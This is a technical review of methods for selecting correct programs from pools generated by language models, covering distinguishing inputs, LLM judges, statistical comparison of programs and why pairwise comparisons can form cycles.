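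Errors in expected outputs may still explain why generated tests did worse than distinguishing inputs. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) also chooses the program that passes the most generated tests. According to the paper, this is useful only if enough of the tests are correct and they separate the candidates well.

The paper's most prominent results are much larger, but they don't measure the effect of distinguishing inputs alone. Qwen-Coder-14B solved 44.8% of problems without the system, 51.5% with debugging of a single program, and 64.6% with the full system. Li, Cao and colleagues credit the last 13.1 points to selection, but that gain also includes the benefit of choosing from 16 programs instead of one, and any reasonable way of choosing would have produced some of it.

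S* also sometimes chose a faulty program when a correct one was available. On CodeContests, it raised the share of problems solved by o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 32.7% to 48.5%. At least one of the programs was correct for 58.2% of the problems, so S* chose a faulty program for about one in six of those problems.

### A partial replication of S*

He, Wang and colleagues later tested a version of S* that had no access to public tests. They compared it with majority voting and with their own method, DiffCodeGen, which finds inputs with a fuzzer. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved with 18 programs per problem.

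| Model | Majority vote | Version of S* | DiffCodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Coder-0.5B | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen-Coder-1.5B | 11.0 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen-Coder-3B | 25.9 | 22.6 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-Coder-7B | 37.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 |
| Qwen-Coder-14B | 50.8 | 46.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen-Coder-32B | 45.5 | 44.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.6 | 47.7 | 54.4 |

The tested version of S* beat the vote for only three of the seven models, but it may have left out the most important step of the original, in which a model looks at two different outputs and decides which is better. As He, Wang and colleagues describe it, this version gives both programs a point whenever their outputs match. The winner is then the program that agrees most often with the others, which is a kind of vote.

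The vote's figures are also in some doubt, because four of the seven are identical to those in the original S* paper, which used 16 programs instead of 18. So this experiment provides little evidence on whether judging outputs works. It suggests that model-written inputs are of limited use if the system only counts agreements.

Because of the extra work, the version of S* used 27.2 million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) with Qwen-Coder-7B, compared with 6.9 million for the vote and 1.1 million for DiffCodeGen.

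### How ExPairT-LLM works

ExPairT-LLM, by Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, makes less use of chance than S*. It is based on *exact learning*, a theory of how to identify an unknown object by asking questions about it. The system asks a language model two kinds of question:

- A *pairwise membership query* shows the task, some inputs and two sets of outputs, and asks which set fits the task better. It doesn't show the code.
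- A *pairwise equivalence query* shows the task and two programs, and asks for an allowed input on which they differ. The model can answer that there is none.

ExPairT-LLM starts with a few inputs and groups the programs by their outputs. A membership query compares each pair of groups, and the group with the most wins advances. ExPairT-LLM then uses equivalence queries to compare the first program in that group with each of the others. If the model proposes an input, ExPairT-LLM runs both programs on it to check that their outputs differ. If they do, it uses the input to split the group and runs another round of comparisons. When it finds no more differences, it returns the first program.

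For the four largest-sum programs, the input [2, −5, 3, 4] again puts A and D in one group and B and C in the other. The judge prefers A and D's output, 7, to B and C's output, 4, so A and D remain. An equivalence query then finds the input [−3, −1], on which A returns 0 and D returns −1. The judge prefers −1, so ExPairT-LLM returns D. ExPairT-LLM avoids the mistake in the S* example because it compares groups only on inputs for which all members of a group return the same output.

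If the pool contains a correct program and the judge never makes a mistake, ExPairT-LLM always returns a correct program. The group with the correct program beats every other group, so it ranks first. If that group also contains a faulty program, the equivalence queries find a difference and split the group. Each split leaves a smaller group, so the process must end. With 25 programs, it needs at most 300 queries of each kind, one for each pair.

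### What happens when the judge makes mistakes?

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen also calculate how often the right group would win with an imperfect judge. They assume that the judge picks right outputs over wrong ones with probability *p*, greater than one half. They also assume that it picks at random between two wrong sets of outputs and that its choices are independent.

Let *n* be the number of wrong groups and *X* the number of them that the right group beats. Let *Y* be the number of other wrong groups that a particular wrong group beats. That group can get at most one more win, by beating the right group. So if *X* is at least *j* + 2, and no wrong group beats more than *j* other wrong groups, the right group comes first. This is true for any *j*, and it gives the bound

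P(right group wins) ≥ P(*X* ≥ *j* + 2) × [1 − *n* P(*Y* > *j*)].

The second factor accounts for the chance that any of the *n* wrong groups gets unusually lucky. In simulations with *p* of at least 0.9 and at least 25 wrong groups, the right group won at least 89% of the time.

Most real pools have far fewer groups. In one set of experiments, ExPairT-LLM made an average of 16 output comparisons per task, about as many as it takes to compare every pair of six groups once. With six groups and *p* = 0.9, the right group wins all five of its comparisons 59% of the time. It has more wins than any other group 74% of the time, and it is chosen a little over 80% of the time if we break ties at random. So counting wins makes up for some mistakes, but it still picks the right group less often than the judge gets a single comparison right, which is 90% of the time.

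The mistakes may not be independent, either. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen argue that they are independent because the model has no memory of earlier queries, but a model can repeat a mistake without remembering it. If it interprets the largest-sum task as allowing an empty segment, it will probably choose 0 over −1 for every list of negative numbers.

On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, o1-mini judged outputs well but was less reliable at finding distinguishing inputs. It picked the right outputs 87% of the time for CodeLlama's programs and 96% for DeepSeek-Coder's. When one program in a pair was correct and the other faulty, it found a distinguishing input for 72% of CodeLlama's pairs and 61% of DeepSeek-Coder's.

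Missing a difference often does no harm. Suppose the winning group has nine correct programs and one faulty one. If a correct program is first, ExPairT-LLM returns it even if it never detects the faulty one. If the faulty program is first, the model has nine chances to find a difference. With a 61% success rate and independent attempts, it would miss all nine in only about one in 5,000 such cases. The risk is higher when the difference is hard to find, because all nine attempts may fail for the same reason.

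### ExPairT-LLM compared with CodeT, B4 and voting

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen compared ExPairT-LLM with two methods that use generated tests. CodeT prefers programs that pass many of the tests and agree with many other programs. B4 uses Bayesian statistics to estimate which programs are correct, based on the tests each one passes.

The table shows how often each method chose a correct program from the 25 available for each task. ExPairT-LLM used o1-mini as its judge. The HumanEval and MBPP figures are averages over the five models that wrote the programs. Codex wrote all the programs for APPS, which includes harder contest problems.

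| Task set | First program | CodeT | B4 | ExPairT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 67.6% | 72.5% | 91.6% |
| MBPP | 50.0% | 75.4% | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| APPS | 25.8% | 50.2% | 54.3% | 81.4% |

Across the eleven combinations of model and task set, ExPairT-LLM beat B4 by an average of 13.0 points and CodeT by 16.6. The gain over B4 ranged from zero for Codex on MBPP to 30.1 points for CodeGen on HumanEval. On each task set, the overall improvement was too large to plausibly be due to chance.

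On HumanEval, removing equivalence queries lowered the success rate by 7.7 points. Picking the largest group instead of asking which outputs were right lowered it by 24.6 points, which is the most direct evidence that judging outputs can work better than voting. However, the models that wrote these programs were fairly weak, so the largest group was probably wrong more often than it would be with better programs.

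ExPairT-LLM needed about 26 queries per task, 16 to compare outputs and 10 to look for differences. CodeGen's programs needed 25 output comparisons on average, while those by DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the five models, needed only 5, because better programs agree more often and so form fewer groups. DeepSeek-Coder's programs needed more queries to look for differences, because the winning group has more members to check.

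### Why are ExPairT-LLM's gains larger than S*'s?

Part of the difference comes from which tasks count. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen leave out tasks for which all the programs are correct or none are. This is a sensible way to measure selection, because no method can affect the result on those tasks, but it makes the gains look larger. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, all the programs are correct for 50, none are for 20, and only some are for the other 30. If one method chooses correctly on 24 of the 30 and another on 21, their success rates on those tasks are 80% and 70%, a difference of 10 points. Over all 100 tasks, their success rates are 74% and 71%, a difference of 3 points.

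Both studies tested o1-mini on 511 LiveCodeBench problems, where ExPairT-LLM had a success rate of 95.8% and S* had 85.3%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because ExPairT-LLM's figure apparently leaves out every problem that none of its programs solved, while S*'s figure includes such problems as failures.

The alternatives were also weaker in the ExPairT-LLM study. B4 and CodeT used existing tests, while ExPairT-LLM could ask a reasoning model new questions. We don't know how well B4 would have done if o1-mini had written its tests. On HumanEval, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen also removed the examples that come with the tasks. In the S* study, every method had already used such examples to eliminate some faulty programs, so distinguishing inputs had fewer left to rule out.

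Another experiment used newer reasoning models both to write ten programs and to judge them. Compared with submitting the first program each model wrote, ExPairT-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 24.0 points, including 32.8 for o1-mini and 18.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Like the largest gains in the S* paper, these come partly from having more programs to choose from.

ExPairT-LLM didn't test whether a judge can choose between whole programs by reading them, which Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen consider too hard for language models. The best evidence on whether distinguishing inputs work better than reading the code is therefore still S*'s gain of 1.9 points, from a single run with older models. ExPairT-LLM provides stronger evidence that judging outputs can work better than voting or relying on generated tests, at least with weak programs and a strong judge.

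### Newer models and larger programs

Neither result seems to have been replicated with the strongest models of 2026. Better models could change the results in either direction, because they are better at finding distinguishing inputs and judging outputs but also better at reading code. They also write fewer faulty programs, so there is less to gain from choosing well, and the remaining faults may be harder to find.

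The newer results mostly concern other ways of choosing. DiffCodeGen's fuzzing and grouping raised GPT-5 nano's score from 88.5% to 91.2% on one set of LiveCodeBench problems and from 82.5% to 87.1% on another, so inputs that separate programs can still help a fairly strong model. The Agentic Verifier's inputs also led to better choices than random inputs did, and Arbiter came close to choosing perfectly by reviewing programs one at a time. None of these experiments compared judging outputs with judging code.

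Other recent systems don't use a language model to judge outputs. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) removes programs that fail the public examples, groups the rest by symbolic execution, and picks a program from the largest group. *CodeScaler* (2026) trains a model to score each program and chooses the highest-scoring one, without running any tests. A comparison of these methods would need to give each the same programs and the same amount of computing. Otherwise, a method that makes dozens of extra queries might win only because it uses more computing.

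There is even less evidence for whole software projects. Li, Cao and colleagues studied only contest problems. ExPairT-LLM is designed for functions that always return the same output for the same input, so it doesn't suit programs that mainly change a database or make random choices. PatchDiff found tests that separate repairs to real projects, but people often couldn't tell from the task description whether a repair was right. A language model choosing between two repairs would often face the same problem.

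## How can two solutions be ranked when each fails where the other succeeds?

When each program fails where the other succeeds, whoever chooses the test input can decide which one wins. Program A is right and B is wrong on [2, −5, 3, 4], but B is right and A is wrong on [−3, −1]. A careful judge who sees only one of these inputs would pick the program that got it right.

A single input from an interested party is therefore weak evidence. Suppose the judge initially thinks A and B are equally likely to be the more reliable program in practice. A's supporter would submit [2, −5, 3, 4] whichever program was more reliable, so the judge has no reason to change that opinion. The judge learns only that B fails on at least one input where A succeeds.

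### Letting each side submit an input

A simple remedy is to ask B's supporter for an input too. If each supporter produces a deciding input in favour of their own program, the judge knows that the programs are incomparable.

If only A's supporter finds an input that favors A, A may be strictly more correct, or B's supporter may have missed an input that favors B. Giving both sides the same time and tools is fairest, since otherwise the side with the better search tool could win even when each program succeeds where the other fails.

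Once each program has been shown to fail where the other succeeds, more inputs of the same kind add nothing. A thousand lists of negative numbers would only show A's bug again. To rank the programs, the judge has to decide which failures matter more, which can't be determined from the inputs alone.

The judge can also leave the pair unranked. AlBlwi and colleagues defend this choice for a similar problem, comparing two test sets that expose different failures. They argue that neither set is better, and that a numerical score loses precision by ranking them anyway. Leaving programs unranked requires no further assumptions, but it doesn't help someone who has to install one of them.

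### Weighing inputs by how often they occur

If the judge knows which inputs people will use, the natural choice is the program that fails less often on them. Suppose every element is equally likely to be 1 or −1. For lists of length two, the choice is B, because A fails on 1 of the 4 lists and B fails on none. For lists of length three, the choice is A, which fails on 1 of the 8 lists while B fails on 2. A's lead grows at length four, where A fails on 1 of the 16 lists and B fails on 5.

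If people use lists of both two and three elements, the ranking depends on the mixture. Let *q* be the share of lists with three elements. The probabilities of failure are

A: (1 − *q*)/4 + *q*/8  B: *q*/4.

These are equal when *q* is 2/3. B is better if fewer than two thirds of the lists have three elements, and A is better if more do. Two groups of users with different lists can therefore disagree about which program is better and both be right.

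### Estimating the difference from a sample

Real inputs are usually too varied to count in this way, but the judge can take a random sample of them and run both programs. Suppose a sample of 200 lists gives these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 180 | 15 |
| A wrong | 5 | 0 |

A is right on 195 lists and B on 185, so A's estimated reliability is 5 percentage points higher. The 180 lists on which both are right add the same amount to each total, so the difference depends only on the 15 lists where only A is right and the 5 where only B is right.

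This also saves work. Matching outputs are either both right or both wrong, so the judge only has to find the right answers for the 20 lists where the outputs differ.

*McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether a split like 15 to 5 could easily be due to chance. If the programs were equally reliable, each of the 20 lists would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

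2 × (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504) / 2²⁰ ≈ 4.1%.

The numbers in brackets count the ways 20 tosses can give 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 heads. So there is some evidence that A is more reliable for these users, but the size of its advantage is uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 9.3 points.

The test result should always appear with the estimated difference. If the sample had 2,000 lists and both programs were right on 1,980 of them, a split of 15 to 5 on the other 20 would still give a test result of 4.1%, but A's estimated advantage would be only half a percentage point.

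### Why can't inputs from an adversarial search serve as the sample?

McNemar's test assumes that the inputs are a random sample from the uses that matter. An adversarial search instead looks for failures, so the number it finds depends on where and how long it looks.

For example, a tool that finds B's failure on [1, 1, −1] can go on to [2, 2, −1], [3, 3, −1] and so on, producing a thousand deciding inputs for A from one bug. If another tool stops after finding ten inputs that favour B, McNemar's test on all 1,010 would seem to prove that A is far more reliable, even if people only use two-element lists, on which B never fails.

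Results can also depend on the choice of inputs even when nobody is trying to favour one side. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programs written by twelve language models fail the same tests. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance, the average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size.

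Adversarial inputs can still help estimate reliability if they reveal a whole class of failures. Once someone has used [−3, −1] to work out that A fails on every list of negative numbers, they can count how many such lists people have submitted.

### Weighing failures by severity

A program that fails less often may still do more harm. If the judge can put a number on the harm from each failure, a program's expected harm is the sum of each failure's probability multiplied by its harm.

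On the lists of length three, B fails twice as often as A, so B is still the better choice if one of A's failures is more than twice as bad as one of B's. Suppose the numbers are a fund's monthly gains and losses, and the program reports its best period. On a list of only losses, A reports 0, which hides that every period lost money. On [1, 1, −1], B reports a gain of 1 instead of 2. An investor might well consider A's mistake more than twice as bad.

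The harm a failure does is hard to estimate, and people may disagree about it. But here they only need to agree on whether A's failures are more than twice as harmful as B's.

### Requiring certain inputs to pass

Some failures may be unacceptable even if they are rare. The judge can then list required inputs and reject any program that fails one of them.

This brings back the problem of who chooses the inputs. Requiring [−3, −1] eliminates A, requiring [2, −5, 3, 4] eliminates B, and requiring both inputs eliminates both solutions. Someone with no stake in the result should therefore choose the required inputs, preferably before seeing how the candidates do on them.

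Passing the required inputs also doesn't show that a program is correct. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), AI coding agents wrote 48 programs that passed all 200 random tests required for acceptance, but 21 of them failed at least once in a million further tests.

### Combining or repairing the programs

It may be possible to use both programs. For the largest-sum task, A's output is never below the right answer and B's is never above it. If the outputs match, both are therefore right. If they differ, A is right when the list contains a number that is zero or positive, and B is right otherwise. A program that runs both and follows this rule is correct on every list.

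But anyone who knows exactly where A fails could repair it by changing its starting value, which gives program D. The two supporters' inputs are then useful tests of D, because a program that improves on both A and B must handle both inputs correctly.

If nobody knows where each program fails, a checker may be able to choose between their outputs. A technique called *recovery blocks* runs one program and tries another if the first output fails a check. The checker must be reliable and fast enough to use on every input.

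With three or more programs, the system can return the output that most of them agree on. This works best when the programs fail on different inputs. Suppose instead that the best of three programs is right wherever the middle one is, and the middle one is right wherever the worst is. Then at least two programs are right exactly when the middle one is, so the vote is no better than the middle program and may be worse than the best one.

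Ron and colleagues tested voting in all 17,296 groups of three from their 48 programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the chance of passing every test for a problem was 88% for a single program and 91% for a vote among five. This improvement was less than half of what they would have expected if the programs had failed independently.

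### How common are incomparable pairs?

Some of the evidence comes from mutation testing, where researchers use *subsumption* to identify redundant mutants. One mutant subsumes another if at least one test detects the first and every test that detects the first also detects the second, so the second fails wherever the first does. AlBlwi and colleagues show that this is essentially relative correctness, with the original program as the specification.

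*Establishing Theoretical Minimal Sets of Mutants* (Ammann, Delamaro and Offutt, 2014) used subsumption to find the smallest set of mutants that a tester needs. *Mutant Subsumption Graphs* (Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues, 2014) represented the relation as a graph. Once we merge mutants that fail the same tests, those that no other mutant subsumes are called *dominators*. Any two dominators are incomparable, because each fails a test that the other passes.

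In *Analyzing the Validity of Selective Mutation with Dominator Mutants* (Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues, 2016), seven small C programs averaged 4,850 mutants each but only 41 dominators. Even 41 dominators form 820 incomparable pairs. The total is probably much larger, because two mutants that aren't dominators can also be incomparable.

The number of tests also limits how many incomparable pairs we can see. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016) gives a formula for the largest possible number of dominators. With five tests, the maximum is ten, which occurs, for example, when each dominator fails a different pair of tests. Adding a test may also show that a mutant that seemed to subsume another is incomparable with it.

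AlBlwi and colleagues calculated how often subsumption would occur if mutants failed random sets of tests. Any one test has four equally likely results: both mutants fail, neither fails, only the first fails, or only the second fails. Only a test that the first mutant fails and the second passes prevents the first from subsuming the second. With *T* tests, the probability of subsumption is therefore about (3/4)ᵀ, or 0.3% for 20 tests, so almost all pairs would be incomparable.

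Published graphs contain far more subsumption than this. A likely reason is that some mutants fail almost every test, including the tests that detect subtler mutants.

Mutants are small variations on one program, so they may not resemble independent attempts at a task. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded which tests each of many faulty contest programs failed. They measured the variety of failures by the rank of this table, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. The rank was below 20 for most problems. But rank doesn't count incomparable pairs. If one program fails only test 1 and another fails tests 1 and 2, their rows are independent, even though the first program is better on these tests.

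No published study seems to have counted incomparable pairs among programs written by language models, but we can estimate the number from the results of Ron and colleagues. They repeated a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, using coding agents instead of human programmers. Each program had to check radar data against 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor.

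The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In another 56, the correlation between their failures was zero or negative, so the programs are incomparable. If one program failed only on inputs where the other also failed, the correlation would be positive, because the second program would fail every time the first did but on only a small share of inputs overall.

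The correlations don't show whether the remaining 33 pairs are incomparable. The number of incomparable pairs is therefore between 56 and 89, or 27% to 42% of the 210 pairs. That is 5% to 8% of all 1,128 pairs of accepted programs, because 27 of the programs never failed in the tests.

Incomparable pairs were more common when different agent systems had written the two programs. At least 50 of 158 such pairs were incomparable, compared with at least 6 of 52 pairs from the same system. But many programs from different systems made the same mistake. They checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by measuring the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

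These figures come from one task, and some of the failures may be defensible. The specification was ambiguous about how to measure certain angles, and two reasonable methods gave different results in very close cases.

The choice between two incomparable programs may also matter very little. Of the 21 programs that failed, 20 failed on fewer than 1,000 of the million test inputs, so the measured reliability of any two of those 20 differed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

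## Can comparisons by distinguishing inputs form a cycle?

They can, even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose a judge compares the largest-sum programs A, B and C in pairs, using a different list for each pair:

- On [2, −5, 3, 4], A is right and B is wrong.
- On [1, 2], B is right and C is wrong.
- On [−3, −1], C is right and A is wrong.

The judge would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This *cycle* doesn't rank the programs, because each one wins one comparison and loses the other.

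B is strictly more correct than C, so a cycle can include a pair with a definite order. But in a cycle of three, at least two of the pairs must be incomparable. If A were more correct than B, and B more correct than C, then A would be right wherever C is, and no input could favour C over A.

### The smallest cycle

Let P, Q and R be three programs that each pass two of three inputs:

| Input | P | Q | R |
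|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | fail | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail |
| 3 | fail | pass | pass |

Comparisons can form a cycle, as when P beats Q on input 1, Q beats R on input 2, and R beats P on input 3. A cycle of three programs needs at least three inputs, because no input can decide two of the comparisons. For example, Q fails the input on which P beats it but passes the one on which it beats R.

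Each pair also has an input that favours the other program. Input 3 favours Q over P, input 1 favours R over Q, and input 2 favours P over R, so a judge who used these inputs would get the same cycle in reverse.

With two possible inputs for each of three pairs, there are eight ways to choose the inputs. Two produce cycles, and the other six each produce a different one of the six possible rankings of P, Q and R. Someone who controls the inputs can therefore get any ranking, and choosing them at random gives a 1 in 4 chance of a cycle. S*, the selection system by Li and colleagues, could run into this problem because it finds new inputs for each pair.

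### Why one set of pass/fail tests can't produce a cycle

Now suppose the judge runs every program on the same tests and prefers whichever program in a pair wins more of them. Let *s*(P) be the number of tests that P passes, and *w*(P, Q) the number that P passes and Q fails. Tests that both programs pass cancel out, so

*s*(P) − *s*(Q) = *w*(P, Q) − *w*(Q, P).

This means P beats Q exactly when P passes more tests in total. If P beats Q and Q beats R, then *s*(P) > *s*(Q) > *s*(R), so P also beats R. A cycle of any length is impossible because the score would have to fall at every step and still return to its starting value. The proof also works if some tests count for more than others, as long as each test has the same weight in every comparison.

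Of the three lists at the start of this section, A and B each pass two and C passes one, so A and B tie and both beat C. The cycle appeared only because the judge used a single list to compare each pair.

In 1964, the economist Ken-ichi Inada published a similar result about elections. If every voter divides the candidates into just two groups, such as acceptable and unacceptable, majority votes between pairs of candidates can't form a cycle. A pass/fail test divides programs in the same way.

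### Tests with three or more grades

Cycles can return if a test has more than two possible grades. Suppose P, Q and R are all correct and we compare their running times, in seconds:

| Input | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

P is faster than Q on inputs 1 and 3, Q is faster than R on inputs 1 and 2, and R is faster than P on inputs 2 and 3. Each program wins one comparison two to one and loses the other by the same margin, even though the judge used all three inputs for every pair. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for elections in 1785.

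In 1953, David McGarvey proved that majority votes between pairs can produce any pattern of wins and losses if there are enough voters. His voters ranked all the candidates, but his method also works for tests with only three grades. To make P beat Q without affecting any other comparison, we add two tests:

1. P gets the top grade, Q the middle grade and every other program the bottom grade.
2. Every other program gets the top grade, P the middle grade and Q the bottom grade.

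P beats Q on both tests. Every other program loses to P and Q on the first test and beats them on the second, so those comparisons cancel out. The other programs tie with each other on both tests. We can repeat this for every pair, so 600 tests are enough to create any pattern among 25 programs.

We can avoid these cycles by adding up the grades instead of counting wins. In the table, each program takes six seconds in total, so all three tie. But adding up the times assumes that a second saved on one input is worth as much as a second saved on another.

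Adding up different kinds of measurement, such as accuracy and speed, is even harder. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for cycles in published results of language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It used six measurements, including accuracy, running time and length of output, and took them three at a time. For each subject, one model counted as better than another if it did better on at least two of the three. The paper concludes that cycles are widespread when accuracy and efficiency both count. However, a subject counted as cyclic if any of the 20 possible sets of three measurements produced a cycle among any three models, so this doesn't mean that most comparisons are part of a cycle.

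### A correct program can't be part of a cycle

A fully correct program is right on every allowed input, so if the judge can answer "both" or "neither", the program loses a comparison only when the judge makes a mistake. Every program in a cycle loses at least once, so either all of them are faulty or the judge made a mistake.

A cycle among faulty programs doesn't prevent us from choosing a correct program if the pool contains one that beats them all. If we add a correct program D, it beats A on [−3, −1] and beats B and C on [2, −5, 3, 4]. D then has three wins, while A, B and C still have one each.

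A judge that can't answer "both" or "neither" could produce a cycle even when every comparison uses the same inputs. ExPairT-LLM, the system by Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, compares all its groups on the same inputs but requires the judge to pick one of two lists of outputs. If the lists came from P, Q and R on inputs 1, 2 and 3, each would contain two right outputs and one wrong one. The judge would have no reason to prefer any of them, so it could pick P over Q, Q over R and R over P.

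### How often do a judge's mistakes cause cycles?

Suppose three programs have a true order, from best to worst, and a judge compares each pair on an input that reflects this order. The judge is right with probability *p*, independently for each pair. There are two ways to get a cycle. The judge can be wrong only about the best and worst programs, which has probability *p*²(1 − *p*), or right only about those two, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)². The total is

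*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*(1 − *p*).

A judge who is right 90% of the time therefore produces a cycle 9% of the time, and one who tosses a coin does so 25% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the judge makes at least one mistake in 27% of sets of three, so about two thirds of the sets with a mistake contain no cycle. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. On the largest-sum task, a judge who always prefers the larger number would never produce a cycle, but would often be wrong.

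The available measurements come from language models comparing pieces of text, usually with no single right answer. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers to a wide range of instructions. For each set of three answering models, it counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences were inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three models were similarly good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 20.9% to 22.9%, not far below the rate expected from coin tosses.

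This happened partly because the order of the answers affected the judges. When Xu and colleagues swapped the answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive to order, and averaging its preferences over both orders reduced its inconsistencies by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order. But it was sometimes inconsistent even when the order made no difference. Asking it to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but more inconsistent overall. Letting it declare ties made it more sensitive to order and more inconsistent.

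Newer judges have the same problem. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, the rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the study treats a set of three as untestable if one answer wins both of the first two comparisons.

A large pool can contain many cycles even if only a small share of its sets of three form one. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four language models compare the summaries that eight systems wrote for each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the sets of three formed a cycle. But eight summaries make 56 sets of three, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. A pool of 25 programs makes 2,300 sets of three, so a rate of 1% would mean 23 cycles.

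If these cycles came only from random mistakes, a judge could remove most of them by answering each question several times and taking the majority answer. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that this often wouldn't work. It tested several language models and found that a single ranking plus random noise couldn't explain the choices of any model on any dataset. For example, when gpt-oss-20b had to choose which of two people to sacrifice, it chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

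A model might make choices that form a cycle if it weighs several criteria at once, because the criteria can conflict like the preferences of Condorcet's voters. This should be less of a problem when the judge only has to decide which output is right, but it could still happen when both outputs are wrong or the task is unclear.

### Counting wins

S* and ExPairT-LLM both choose the group that wins the most comparisons. This rule, proposed in 1951, is called *Copeland's method*. In a cycle of three programs, each has one win, so all three tie.

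Neither system's published algorithm includes a rule for ties. Both choose the group with the highest score, and in many programming languages the standard function for finding a maximum returns the first of any tied items. In ExPairT-LLM, that would be the group whose first program appears earliest in the list, which has nothing to do with quality.

When two programs are tied, the judge can choose the one that beat the other, but this doesn't work in a cycle of three, where each program has beaten one of the others. The judge could instead look for more inputs, count how many each program passes, or choose at random and record the tie.

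Copeland's method can also produce a clear winner only because the pool contains a duplicate. Suppose P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, so all three tie with one win each. If someone submits a second copy of Q, P beats both copies and has two wins, while R and each copy of Q have one. S* and ExPairT-LLM put programs with matching outputs in the same group, so exact copies don't cause this problem. But a near-copy of Q that gives a different output on one of the inputs used for grouping forms a separate group. If both versions of Q lose to P and beat R, whichever version beats the other has two wins, the same as P, and R is no longer tied for first place.

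Another way to deal with a cycle is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. For P, Q and R, three rankings contradict only one comparison each, so there is still no winner. Gupta and Kumar tried this method on their summaries. Compared with counting wins, it matched human rankings slightly better for one judge, slightly worse for another, and equally well for the other two. Each difference was equivalent to one pair of systems changing places, so the test was too small to show which method is better.

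Comparing every program with one fixed rival doesn't solve the problem either. If the rival is P, then R beats it and Q loses to it, which gives the ranking R, P, Q. If the rival is Q, the ranking is P, Q, R. Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of this with 20 language models. There were no cycles after they averaged each pair's results over all the instructions and both orders, but only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever model served as the rival. (Some of these changes may just be similar models swapping places.)

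### Replacing one program with another

Cycles are especially troublesome when someone tries to improve a program by repeatedly replacing it with one that beats it. Suppose a team is using program C. B beats C on [1, 2], so the team switches to B. A beats B on [2, −5, 3, 4], so the team switches to A. Then C beats A on [−3, −1], so the team switches back to C. Each switch was to a program that did better on the latest input, but the team is again using C, which is strictly less correct than B.

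Researchers have studied this problem in *coevolution*, a method in which a computer varies and selects candidate solutions and their tests or opponents at the same time. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) use simple games between numbers to show how a population of candidates can "chase its own tail" when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

In one of these games, each player is a pair of numbers, and the winner is the player with the larger number in the position where their numbers are closest. For example, (1, 6) beats (4, 5) because their second numbers are closest and 6 is larger than 5. In the same way, (4, 5) beats (2, 4). But (2, 4) beats (1, 6), because their first numbers are closest and 2 is larger than 1. The game has cycles because the position that decides the winner depends on which two players are compared, just as the deciding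 input did for A, B and C.

The usual remedy is to keep the old tests. *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (de Jong and Pollack, 2003) replaces a candidate only if the new one *dominates* it, meaning the new one does at least as well on every current test and better on at least one. If the team had kept [−3, −1] as a test, this rule would have let it switch from C to B but not from B to A, because B passes that test and A fails it. In the paper's early experiments, a looser rule that accepted any candidate that no other candidate dominated sometimes made the candidates worse.

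The strict rule can also stop progress, since a program that fixes ten bugs and introduces one can't replace the old program. *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (de Jong, 2004) describes a collection of candidates and tests that can accept any detectable improvement without getting worse overall.

### How many tests are enough?

Dominance can't form a cycle, because if one program passes every test that a second passes, and the second passes every test that a third passes, the first also passes every test that the third passes. De Jong and Pollack show that one deciding input in each direction for each pair, wherever such an input exists, is enough for the judge to learn which programs dominate which, so it doesn't need every possible test. For *n* programs, this takes at most *n*(*n* − 1) inputs, or 600 for a pool of 25.

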